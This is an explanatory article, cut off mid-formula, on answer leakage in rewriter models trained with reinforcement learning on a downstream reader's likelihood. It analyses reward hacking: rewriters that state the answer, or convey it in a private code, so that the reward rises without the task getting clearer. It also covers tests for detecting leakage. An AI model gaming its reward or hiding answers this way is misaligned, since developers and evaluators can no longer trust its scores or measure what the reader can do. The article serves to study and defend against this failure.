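# Answer leakage when an input-rewriting model is optimized against a downstream model's likelihood

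## How one model is trained on another model's likelihood

Answer leakage is a failure that can occur when developers train one language model, the rewriter, to prepare text for another, the reader. The rewriter turns an input into a new text, such as a clearer question, a summary or a plan, and the reader uses that text to produce the output. Developers can train the rewriter with a likelihood reward, a score that rises when the reader assigns the correct output a higher probability. The rewriter can raise this score through clarification, which makes the task easier to understand but leaves the reader to work out the answer. It can also raise the score through answer leakage, which conveys the answer itself, openly or in code. Developers cannot distinguish the two from the score alone. The term "rewriter" also covers retrievers, which pick documents instead of writing them, and AI teachers,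 which write explanations for a student model.

### One question and two models

The question "What is half of 12 plus 8?" can mean half of 12, plus 8, which gives 14, or half of the sum of 12 and 8, which gives 10. In this example, the question is x, and the reference answer y is 14, the answer the training data count as correct. The rewriter turns x into a new text z, such as "Divide 12 by 2, then add 8. What is the result?", and the reader receives z as its input.

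A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can therefore look up the probability the reader assigns to "14" without waiting for it to write anything. Suppose the rewrite raises that probability from 0.40 with the original question to 0.90. The rewrite has then helped the reader, which still has to do the arithmetic itself.

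The likelihood reward is the logarithm of that probability. It comes in two forms, depending on what the reader receives:

r = log p(y | z), when the reader receives only the rewrite

r = log p(y | x, z), when the reader receives the original input and the rewrite

The vertical bar means "given". In the first form, z must contain everything the reader needs, as when a summary replaces a long document. In the second form, z is added to x, for example as a hint or a plan, so the reader can still rely on x if z is useless.

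With natural logarithms, a few probabilities convert as follows.

| Probability of y | Log-probability | Perplexity, if y is one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.40 | −0.92 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 100 |

So the rewrite above raises the reward from −0.92 to −0.11. Raising the reader's probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30 to the reward, the same as raising it from 0.10 to 1, although the reader would probably still answer wrongly at 0.10.

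For an answer of several tokens the probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. Perplexity, the last column, puts the same information on a per-token scale:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × log p(y | z) )

where N is the number of tokens in y. If the reader gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the log-probability is −1.02 and the perplexity is 1.41. Lower means easier to predict. *OPERA* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended reasoning, relies on the fact that minimizing perplexity and maximizing log-likelihood come to the same thing for a given answer. Across many answers they differ slightly, because dividing by N stops long answers from dominating.

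### From the reader's probability to the rewriter's weights

A rewrite is made of discrete words, which can't be adjusted gradually toward better ones, so developers usually train the rewriter with reinforcement learning. The rewriter produces several rewrites of the same question, the reader scores each, and an update to the rewriter's weights makes the high-scoring rewrites more likely. The reader is usually frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed throughout training.

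Much of the work since 2025 uses a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which judges each rewrite against its siblings. For a group of G rewrites with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rewrite i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the rewriter samples four versions of the arithmetic question. One is clear and brings the reader to 0.90, two merely shuffle the words and leave it at 0.40, and one spells out the wrong reading and drops it to 0.10. The log-probabilities average −1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.79, so the advantages are +1.21, +0.18, +0.18 and −1.57. The update raises the probability of every token in the first rewrite and lowers that of every token in the last.

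Under this formula, a group with identical rewards contributes no training signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, tiny differences can count as much as large ones. If the four probabilities had been 0.900, 0.901, 0.901 and 0.902, the best and worst rewrites would have received advantages of roughly the same size as before. So late in training, the rewriter still gets full-strength updates toward wordings that help the reader only slightly.

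Most of these systems add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the rewriter as it stood at the start. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) × log( P(z) / Q(z) )

The divergence between the trained rewriter and the reference model is zero when the two agree. If the reference model chose evenly between two wordings and the rewriter now picks one nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty keeps the rewriter's prose close to ordinary language, but it does not measure whether that prose contains the answer.

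A retriever doesn't need the sampling, because it gives each candidate document a numerical score and gradients can pass through those scores. In *REPLUG*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) trained a retriever this way to agree with a frozen reader's likelihoods.

### Why developers use likelihood

The simpler alternative is to let the reader answer and mark the answer right or wrong. On a hard question, all four rewrites may then score zero, which leaves the rewriter nothing to learn from. Log-probability still ranks a rewrite that raises the reader's probability of the correct answer to 0.01 above one that leaves it at 0.001. A reward with this property is usually called "dense", and *GeneralThinker* (2026) gives this as the reason for replacing a binary reward with a likelihood one. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) rewards AI teachers with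 a student model's log-probabilities for the same reason.

Using likelihood also removes the need for an answer checker. A rule can check whether two numbers match, but no rule can decide whether a proof, a summary or a chapter of a novel is correct. For these tasks, a developer with one good reference answer can instead compute the probability the downstream model assigns to it, which takes a single pass over that answer.

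The best evidence that the signal works comes from a related setup in which a model writes a chain of reasoning and is rewarded by the probability that it then gives the reference answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the plain probability as the reward. In expectation, this equals the score from sampling an answer and checking for an exact match, but it is less noisy. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriFree with several related rewards. Only log-probability did well in all the tests, which covered mathematics with short checkable answers and questions with long free-form ones. Training with plain probability stalled on the long answers because the chance of reproducing hundreds of tokens exactly is close to zero whatever the reasoning. Log-probability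 only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference text for those answers, and the reasoning shrank and stayed very short, so a reward that is easy to compute for every kind of answer does not guarantee that the intermediate text helps produce the answer.

Another known weakness of the signal is that it measures the probability of one particular wording. *RLPR* (2025) found that the likelihood of the whole answer was too sensitive to synonyms and switched to the average probability per token. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reward errors, that average separated good answers from bad ones on general questions with a score of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human labels. A rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model-based one 0.69. The average probability still gave correct paraphrases too little credit. Another variant, NOVER, avoids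 the absolute scale by converting perplexities into a ranking within each group, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

### Which rewriters use it

Two early systems often come up as examples of rewriters trained on a reader's feedback, and neither relies mainly on the likelihood of y.

In *PRewrite*, Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite the task instruction, such as "Answer the question", and gave the frozen reader the same rewritten instruction for every input. Their standard reward measured whether the reader's answers matched the correct ones, using accuracy for classification and exact match for questions. In an appendix, they tried other rewards on news sorting (AG News), film reviews (SST-2) and factual questions (Natural Questions).

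| Reward for the rewriter | AG News | SST-2 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original instruction) | 76.9 | 96.3 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy or exact match | 84.5 | 96.5 | 29.3 |
| F1 (word overlap with y) | 84.5 | 96.6 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity of y | 60.1 | 95.8 | 12.7 |
| Perplexity plus F1 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 32.3 |

Only the last two rows of the table use likelihood. Likelihood on its own did worse than leaving the instruction unchanged on all three tasks, and it nearly halved the score on Natural Questions. Combined with F1, it gave the best result on that dataset. Kong and colleagues attribute the failures to the loose link between perplexity and the final metric. Answer leakage is an unlikely cause, because a single instruction cannot hold the answers to 79,168 training questions. The results are a more general warning that a downstream model can assign y a higher probability on average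 and still generate something else.

The other early system rewrites follow-up questions in a conversation, such as "And where was she born?", into questions that stand alone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*. The reader received the rewrite and a passage but not the conversation. One reward for training the rewriter was the F1 overlap between the reader's answer and y, which doesn't use the reader's probabilities. Another, "confidence", was the probability the reader gave to its own most probable answer, regardless of y. Neither is a likelihood reward in the sense defined above.

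Training the rewriter on the reader's confidence still worked slightly better than training it on F1. The reader's F1 score was 53.60 with a rewriter trained only to imitate human rewrites, 54.27 after training on F1 and 54.61 after training on confidence. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to granularity, because a small change of wording often changes the confidence but leaves the answer, and so the F1 reward, unchanged. The risk is that confidence rises just as readily when the reader becomes sure of a wrong answer. *LODESTAR* (2026) takes a similar approach. It trains a prompt writer on shifts in a frozen reader's entropy, a measure of how widely the reader spreads its probability, and keeps reference answers out of the prompt writer's input.

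Many systems that reward the likelihood of y appeared in 2025. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) gives a clear example of the second form, log p(y | x, z). Here x is a digest of a novel so far, z is a plan for the next chapter, and y is the chapter the author actually wrote. The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers the frozen reader's perplexity on that chapter. An improvement under 0.05 percent earns nothing, and 2 percent is enough to earn the maximum. Before training, the plans made the true chapter very slightly harder to predict. Human judges preferred the chapters produced after training to those of the untrained and fine-tuned baselines on almost every measure.

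*Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) uses the first form to train a model that compresses long prompts. The reader receives the compressed text in place of the original, and the reward increases with the average log-probability of a summary made from the full text. This design replaced a reward based on answering questions, which failed because the compressor learned to list many possible answers. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a summarizer that keeps a running memory of a long conversation or document. A separately trained scoring model supplies log p(y | z) at every step, since the result of the task may be available only at the end. The log-probability of y without any summary is subtracted so that a poor summary doesn't score well just because the answer is easy.

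Several recent rewriters are trained with rewards other than likelihood. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, reward a question rewriter when a frozen reader gets the answer right, and subtract a penalty for suspected leaks. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) also uses the frozen reader's accuracy, for questions in many languages. *Less Is More* (2025) trains a compressor for retrieved documents and adds F1 to exact match, because exact match alone is too sparse. For long answers to vague questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, train on pairs of better and worse rewrites, ranked by automatic quality criteria. Among these systems, likelihood is the main reward mostly where y is long and hard to check, since short answers can be scored directly.

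### Three older names for related failures

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. In a common example, repeated in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass behind them and misses a cow indoors. Shortcut learning also explains how a rewriter's leak can go unnoticed. The reader scores very well as long as z carries the answer, and its weakness appears only on questions where the rewriter has no correct answer to pass on.

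Label leakage occurs when a model's input contains information about the correct output that would be missing in real use. For example, a program might predict pneumonia from hospital records that already list the antibiotics doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. Such leakage is ordinarily an accident of data collection, but training a rewriter can itself produce it, because z is the reader's input and the rewriter can write anything in it. Leakage can also harm any model that learns from the text. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two copies of one model, both fine-tuned on reasoning that ended in correct answers. On a mathematics test, the copy trained on examples from a model that had not seen the answers scored 95.1, compared with 95.2 before fine-tuning, while the copy trained on examples from a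 model that had seen them got worse.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without producing the result the designers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It outscored human players without ever finishing the race. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to question rewriters that leak answers, which they describe as scoring well in training and failing badly in new settings. They reward correctness rather than likelihood, so the problem is not specific to likelihood rewards. Reward hacking adds a cause to the other two ideas. Leakage can arise without anyone mislabeling the data or attacking the system, because a rewrite that gives away the answer is a good way to earn the reward as written.

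## The difference between clarifying an input and supplying its answer

A rewriter can give away an answer only if it has the answer or can work it out. An answer-shown rewriter has the reference answer y in its input during training, as when an AI teacher explains a known solution. An answer-blind rewriter receives only the question or document, and y affects it only through the reward. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between models that write explanations. Its "rationalizing" models receive the label they have to explain, and its "reasoning" models receive only the input.

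### What each kind of rewriter can pass on

An answer-shown rewriter can pass on facts about the answer y that the input x does not contain. For example, the answer to "What is half of 12 plus 8?" can be 14 or 10, and nothing in the question shows which reading the author meant. A rewriter given the answer 14 can pick the right reading every time, while an answer-blind rewriter has to guess, or learn from the rewards which reading authors usually intend.

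Information theory expresses this limit as a formula. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much x reduces the uncertainty about y for someone with unlimited skill and time. For an answer-blind rewriter with fixed weights, the rewrite z obeys

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. No processing of x can increase what it reveals about y.

Many questions already determine their answers, so the inequality does not prevent a rewriter from supplying them. For example, "What is 47 times 36?" leaves no uncertainty about y for someone with unlimited skill. A rewriter that does the multiplication and writes "1,692" therefore adds no information in this sense, and neither does one that was shown the answer.

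The inequality also takes the weights as given, and the weights can hold answers. If a rewriter trains repeatedly on the same questions, the rewards can teach it their answers. Pretraining can do the same for well-known test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test set. From these openings alone, the model completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. On a newer test set, the figures were 0 and 2 percent. A rewriter built on such a model could insert an answer remembered from pretraining, even if its training as a rewriter never supplied that answer.

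The evidence of contamination is mixed for the newer Qwen3-4B, which Zhou and colleagues use as their question rewriter. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score of 45.9 percent for it on the MATH problems, compared with 14.8 percent for an older model. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the completion test on a later version of Qwen3-4B and found exact completions for only 3.0 percent of MATH-500. For 1.4 percent, the model came much closer to the original wording than models from other families did. Anand warns that a model can lose word-for-word recall in later training and still benefit from having seen the problems. The low figures therefore do not rule out contamination, but they make it unlikely that Qwen3-4B has memorized MATH-500 as thoroughly as Qwen2.5-Math-7B has.

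Remembered knowledge may also explain some gains in document search. In query expansion, a model that has not seen the answer writes a hypothetical document, which a search system then uses to find real ones. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three fact-checking datasets. Depending on the model, method and dataset, 27.6 to 83.5 percent of the hypothetical documents contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. In one setup, the search found 40.5 percent of the evidence for claims whose hypothetical documents contained such a sentence and 23.8 percent for the others. Without expansion, it found 31 percent across all claims. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reproduce what they already know. However, claims that a model knows about may also be easier to search for even without expansion,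 and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information cannot separate clarification from leakage when x already determines y, because it ignores the effort of getting from one to the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a set of models, V. They write H_V(Y | X) for the average negative log-probability that the best model in V gives y after reading x, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the same quantity without any input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

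I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only realistic models, processing the input can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the plain text even though a language model can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. They describe this increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality applies to mutual information, not V-information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

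Suppose a reader can add but is bad at Roman numerals. The question is "XLVII + XXXVI", and the answer is 83.

| Text the reader receives | Probability of 83 | Log-probability | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLVII + XXXVI | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 47 + 36 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 2.77 |
| 83 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 2.99 |

All three texts determine the answer, so they have the same mutual information with it. For this reader, though, the two rewrites contain much more usable information than the original.

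When the reader receives x and z together, the relevant quantity is what z adds to x. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend V-information to this case by subtracting what a model can already predict from x. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a version for single examples. Applied to one frozen reader, the two ideas give

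gain = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

The second term is the same for every rewrite of a question, so ranking rewrites by the likelihood reward is equivalent to ranking them by usable information. This explains why the reward works, but it does not distinguish clarifying the question ("47 + 36") from supplying its answer ("83").

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem with real explanations. It uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and trains a model to predict the label from the question and an explanation. Human explanations, such as "People can ride horses", added 0.121 of usable information on average. The sentence "The answer is True" (or False) added 0.673, close to the 0.693 needed to go from a coin flip to certainty. A sentence that only combined the question and its answer added 0.505. *REV* (2022) tries to correct for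 this by counting only the information an explanation adds beyond such a combined sentence. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the combined sentence often reveals the label by itself, which leaves almost nothing for a real explanation to add.

### Where simple tests fail

A developer can search the rewrite for the answer string, but this missed most giveaways in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025), where 41 people judged 1,149 hints. Exact matching found only 7.5 percent of the hints that gave away the answer by their judgment, although 83.4 percent of the hints it flagged were giveaways. It missed "It is the first element on the periodic table" as a hint for the question of which atom the Bohr model works for. String matching can also raise false alarms, because some questions contain their own answers, as any faithful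 rewrite of "Which is larger, 7 or 9?" must.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a broader rule for hints to math problems. A language model acting as judge flags any hint that states the answer or a mathematically equivalent expression, and allows methods, reformulations and partial setups. The rule catches "2³ − 1" when the answer is 7. Taken literally, it also catches a hint that only restates the question "47 + 36", because that expression is equivalent to the answer, 83. Whether an expression gives away the answer depends on how much work remains to get from one to the other.

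Another test is whether a model can find the answer from the rewrite alone. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a model can predict the label from it without seeing the question. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another, but add that leaking does not make an explanation bad. The test is useless for a rewriter that replaces the question, because a good rewrite must contain everything needed to find the answer. It suits hints that are supposed to be incomplete. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to hints for multiple-choice questions about images, where the hint writer had seen the correct option. Models given only the hint and the four options did not do significantly better than models given only the options.

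A third approach is to put a wrong answer into the rewrite and see whether the reader repeats it. If "The answer is 83" becomes "The answer is 84" and the reader writes 84, it was copying. But the reader may do the sum itself and write 83, even though the original rewrite leaked the answer. Changing "47 + 36" to "47 + 37" also makes the reader write 84, though that rewrite leaked nothing. The test therefore works only if the developer can change the answer without changing the task, and Jiang and colleagues note that leaking and useful content are usually hard to separate in ordinary prose.

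Developers can also test the rewrite on a different downstream model. If it helps only the original model, it may contain a private code, which is a pattern that model can use to get the answer even though the text's ordinary meaning doesn't give it. The test can't detect an openly stated answer, because that would help any model that understands English. A legitimate clarification can also fail the test if the second model doesn't need it. For example, a model that already handles Roman numerals well gains little from having a sum rewritten as "47 + 36".

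### A definition based on the reader's work

These failures suggest defining leakage and clarification by the work the task assigns to the reader. A rewrite leaks the answer to the extent that it raises the reader's probability of y by supplying the result of that work, and it clarifies the input to the extent that it helps the reader do the work.

A thought experiment makes this more exact. Imagine a second reader, q, that understands the text as well as the real one, including any private code, but cannot do the assigned work. The leakage is whatever the rewrite still adds for q:

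leakage = log q(y | x, z) − log q(y | x)

In the Roman numeral example, q can read numbers but cannot add, so "83" helps it a great deal and "47 + 36" does not help it at all. "More than 80 and less than 90" helps it somewhat, so leakage comes in degrees. *HintEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating hints, separately scores how far a hint narrows down the possible answers, which it calls "convergence", and how far it reveals the answer, which it calls "answer leakage". The separation makes sense for tutoring, where a good hint should rule out some wrong answers. But for a reader that has to estimate the sum itself, a hint that rules out wrong answers would be a partial leak.

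No developer has a perfect q, so any measurement has to approximate it. The definition also requires someone to decide what work the reader is supposed to do, and for many published rewrites that decision changes whether they count as clarifying the input or supplying its answer.

### Hard cases from a published question rewriter

ReQueR, the question rewriter of Zhou and colleagues, is answer-blind and is instructed to write an equivalent question without answering it. It may reason step by step before writing. In one example, it rewrites a question asking for the total of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 as one asking for the sum of an arithmetic series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and has a common difference of 3.

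Zhou and colleagues list this as "linguistic disambiguation", but the original has no ambiguity that affects the answer. Neither 100 nor 200 is a multiple of 3, so it makes no difference whether "between" includes them. The rewriter has found the first and last multiples and identified the series. The reader still has to count 33 terms and multiply by their average, 150, to get 4,950. Little has leaked if the question is meant to test whether the reader can sum a series, but if it is meant to test divisibility, the rewriter has already done the work being tested.

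In another example, the original question is how many vertical asymptotes the graph of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) has. A vertical asymptote is a vertical line that the graph approaches as y goes to positive or negative infinity. ReQueR rewrites this as a question about how many distinct real values of x make the denominator zero. The denominator factors into (x + 3)(x − 2), so both questions have the answer 2.

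This reduction is valid here because the numerator is a constant. For y = (x − 2)/(x² + x − 6), the denominator is still zero at two points, but the factor x − 2 cancels, so the graph has a gap at x = 2 and only one vertical asymptote. Knowing that the reduction is safe therefore requires comparing the numerator with the denominator. The rewrite does not show whether ReQueR did this or applied a shortcut that happened to work. The reader has no reason to check, since its version of the question no longer mentions asymptotes. A reader that can solve quadratic equations would now answer correctly even without knowing what an asymptote is.

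Other published examples range from translating a problem to answering it.

| Original question | What the rewrite supplies | What remains for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A word problem about the weights of "treeks" and "squigs" | Two equations with named unknowns | Solving them |
| The value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ | The rule that powers of i repeat every four exponents | Reducing three exponents and adding |
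| The reflection coefficient of an electrical line | The formula | Inserting the numbers |
| Whether a newspaper must print an advertisement | The relevant legal doctrine, and the point that no state action is involved | Drawing the conclusion |
| Which procedure call exposes a programming error | The error and the kind of input that triggers it | Finding the matching call |
| The meaning of "marginal product" in economics | The definition | Repeating it |

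The last rewrite leaks the answer under any reasonable division of work between the rewriter and the reader. It asks the reader to define marginal product and to specify that it means the extra output from one more unit of a factor, with the other factors held constant. Zhou and colleagues present this as adding a boundary condition. They also write that ReQueR can only activate abilities a reader already has, but this example doesn't fit that claim, because a reader that had never encountered the term in training could still answer correctly. The equations in the first row are harder to judge. They clarify the input if the reader is used as a calculator, but in a school test of word problems, setting up the equations is most of the exercise.

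Rewriting can also remove information needed to answer the question. In one physics example, the problem is to find a car's stopping distance from its speed and a friction coefficient of 0.70. The published rewrite adds the value of gravity but omits the coefficient, which is needed to calculate the distance.

Zhou and colleagues found that two large readers gave responses between 4.8 and 17.3 percent shorter when math questions had been rewritten by ReQueR. They attribute this to clearer logic, but responses would also get shorter if the rewriter had already completed some of the steps. The responses therefore do not show how much of the solving ReQueR has done.

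### When solving the task upstream is a fault

Leakage seems harmless if only the accuracy of the whole pipeline matters. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a small model that writes advice for a larger one and is rewarded based on the final outcome. A user who wants a correct output has no reason to care which model found the answer. By that standard, even the marginal product rewrite is a success.

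This defense works only if the rewriter can still supply the answer after training. A rewriter that was shown reference answers during training usually cannot, because real questions arrive without them. A rewriter that learned to solve the task without seeing the answers still can, but it also passes on its mistakes. ReQueR has 4 billion parameters and rewrites inputs for models with up to 72 billion, so it may supply a worse answer than the stronger model would have given. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the rewrite can mislead the downstream model.

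Leakage is clearly a fault when developers want to measure the downstream model. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) optimizes the questions a model answers to extract facts from text. Before filtering, the process produced questions that contained a correct answer verbatim for 45 to 65 percent of the development samples, depending on the dataset. High scores on those questions would be weak evidence that the model extracts facts well.

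Supplying the answer is also a fault when the reader is supposed to learn. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, student models trained on reasoning written to justify a known answer scored 78.9 on the mathematics test, 16.2 points below those trained on answer-blind reasoning. The trade-off is less stark with human learners. Jangra and Muresan compared fixed hints with hints that adapted to each person's last attempt. After a wrong attempt, 31.3 percent of the adaptive hints led directly to a correct answer, compared with 24.2 percent of the fixed ones. People also reported slightly more often that adaptive hints gave the answer away (18 percent, against 15 percent for fixed hints). The study measured success only on the question being hinted at, so it does not show which kind of hint taught people more.

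Developers who expect to replace the reader have a different reason to avoid leakage. If the rewritten input states the answer openly, a new reader can copy it as well as the old reader did, but a better reader brings no improvement because the answer already comes from the rewriter. If the rewriter conveys the answer in a private code, the new reader may not be able to decode it. A reader meant to catch the rewriter's mistakes also cannot do so if it just repeats the rewriter's answer.

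## Why a likelihood reward favors stating the answer

A rewriter trained on a likelihood reward usually earns more by giving the reader the answer than by making the task clearer. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The reward depends on the rewrite only through the probability the reader gives y.
2. Some text that states y raises that probability more than any text that only clarifies the task.
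3. The rewriter can produce such text.
4. Training finds it.
5. Nothing else in the training objective penalizes it.

The first premise follows from the formula log p(y | x, z), which has no term for how z raised the probability. *OPERA* nevertheless treats a drop in the answer's perplexity as a direct measure of how useful a piece of reasoning is. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that a likelihood reward cannot distinguish an explanation that guides a student step by step from one that only repeats the solution.

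Rewards for correct final answers have a similar gap. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls them underspecified because they do not measure whether the reasoning is complete and sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models learn to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it.

The other four premises depend on the reader, the rewriter and the training setup, and each of them can fail.

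### A worked example

Suppose the reader gives y a probability of 0.20 on the original question, 0.60 after a good clarification and 0.98 after a rewrite that states the answer. The log-probabilities are −1.61, −0.51 and −0.02. Now suppose the rewriter samples three clarifications and one leak. The rewards average −0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Rewrite | Reward | Advantage |
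|---|---|---|
| Each of the three clarifications | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| The leak | −0.02 | +1.73 |

Each clarification tripled the reader's probability of the correct answer, yet the update makes all three less likely.

Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, a leak that brought the reader to only 0.61 would also have received +1.73. If one rewrite in a group of G scores higher than the rest, which are tied, its advantage is √(G − 1) and each of the others gets −1/√(G − 1). In a group of 64, the size Cetin and colleagues used, a lone leak would get +7.9 if the other rewards were tied. Real rewards are rarely tied, so the actual figure would be smaller.

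Clarifications can still receive a positive advantage if the group contains useless rewrites. Replacing one of the three clarifications with a rewrite that leaves the reader's likelihood at 0.20 gives the remaining two an advantage of +0.26 each, the leak +1.10 and the useless rewrite −1.63. Early in training, when useless rewrites are common, the updates can therefore reinforce both clarifying and leaking. They discourage clarifying once most rewrites are good and the group average exceeds a clarification's reward.

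### Copying is easier than solving

The downstream model can still get the answer wrong after reading a clarification, but if the rewritten input states the answer, the model only has to copy it. Language models have components dedicated to copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies separate components that copy whole words made of several tokens.

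In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave two older models 100 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and added the correct answer to the prompt in different forms to measure how much it helped.

| Added to the problem | GPT-4o, % correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 68 |
| A professor's answer, written as a sum with four operations | 24 | 74 |
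| A professor's answer, written as a sum with two operations | 26 | 75 |
| A professor's answer, stated outright | 48 | 94 |
| The answer, labeled as restricted data | 71 | 92 |

The percentages cover only responses in the required format, which for Gemini were as few as 53 of the 100. Giving the model an arithmetic expression equal to the answer, instead of the answer itself, removed most of the gain, even though the expression left little work to do. A reward based on such a model would therefore favor the bare answer.

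Newer models show the same effect. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B on multiple-choice questions in five languages. Average accuracy rose from 49.2 percent to 84.9 percent when the prompt named the correct option as a subject expert's choice.

The models in that experiment had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A likelihood reward usually prevents the reader from reasoning too, because it scores y directly after the rewrite. This favors rewrites that state the answer over those that clarify the question, because the reader may still need to reason to answer a clarified question. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to answer mathematics problems directly, the models got 14 and 18 percent right. The same models got 43 and 57 percent right when they were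 trained on log-probability and could reason first.

These figures are accuracies, but the reward uses probabilities. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured probabilities in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models gave the tokens of a word sequence a fairly low probability when the sequence appeared a second time, but the probability rose steeply with further copies. A small reader may therefore need more than one copy of the answer in its input to give it a high probability, in which case the reward would favor repeating the answer.

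One objection is that some readers discount answers they are given. When Ravikiran and Vohra attributed a wrong option to an expert, the models switched to it in 41.1 percent of the cases they had previously answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 37.0 percent of cases when the option was attributed to an expert, but in only 1.3 percent when it was attributed to "another AI assistant". A rewriter's unsupported answer might have little effect on such a reader.

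The downstream model should accept leaked answers more readily than these wrong ones, because leaked answers are correct. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which models readily accepted outside evidence and preferred evidence that agreed with their existing beliefs. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely on their own knowledge more often when the supplied text is implausible. Training also affects how the leak is worded. If the downstream model ignores answers attributed to an AI but accepts those attributed to experts, rewrites that mention an expert will score higher.

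Models' ability to copy is also limited. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters got worse at continuing a repeated random sequence as the distance to the first copy grew. A rewriter can avoid this problem by putting the answer at the end of its text. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that Pythia models rely on copying more than Qwen3-8B does. Stating the answer is least likely to earn the highest reward on easy tasks. If a clarification raises the downstream model's probability of the correct answer to 0.99 and a stated answer raises it only to 0.98, the reward favors clarifying.

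### Whether the rewriter can supply the answer

A rewriter that is shown the answer can state it just by copying from its input. Cetin and colleagues used teacher models with 7 billion parameters that could not reliably solve the training problems from scratch, but the models' prompts contained the solutions.

An answer-blind rewriter must solve the problem or remember the answer, and a rewriter weaker than its reader will often get it wrong. Suppose it states an answer that is right with probability q, and a wrong statement drops the reader's probability of y to 0.02. Its average reward is

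q × (−0.02) + (1 − q) × (−3.91)

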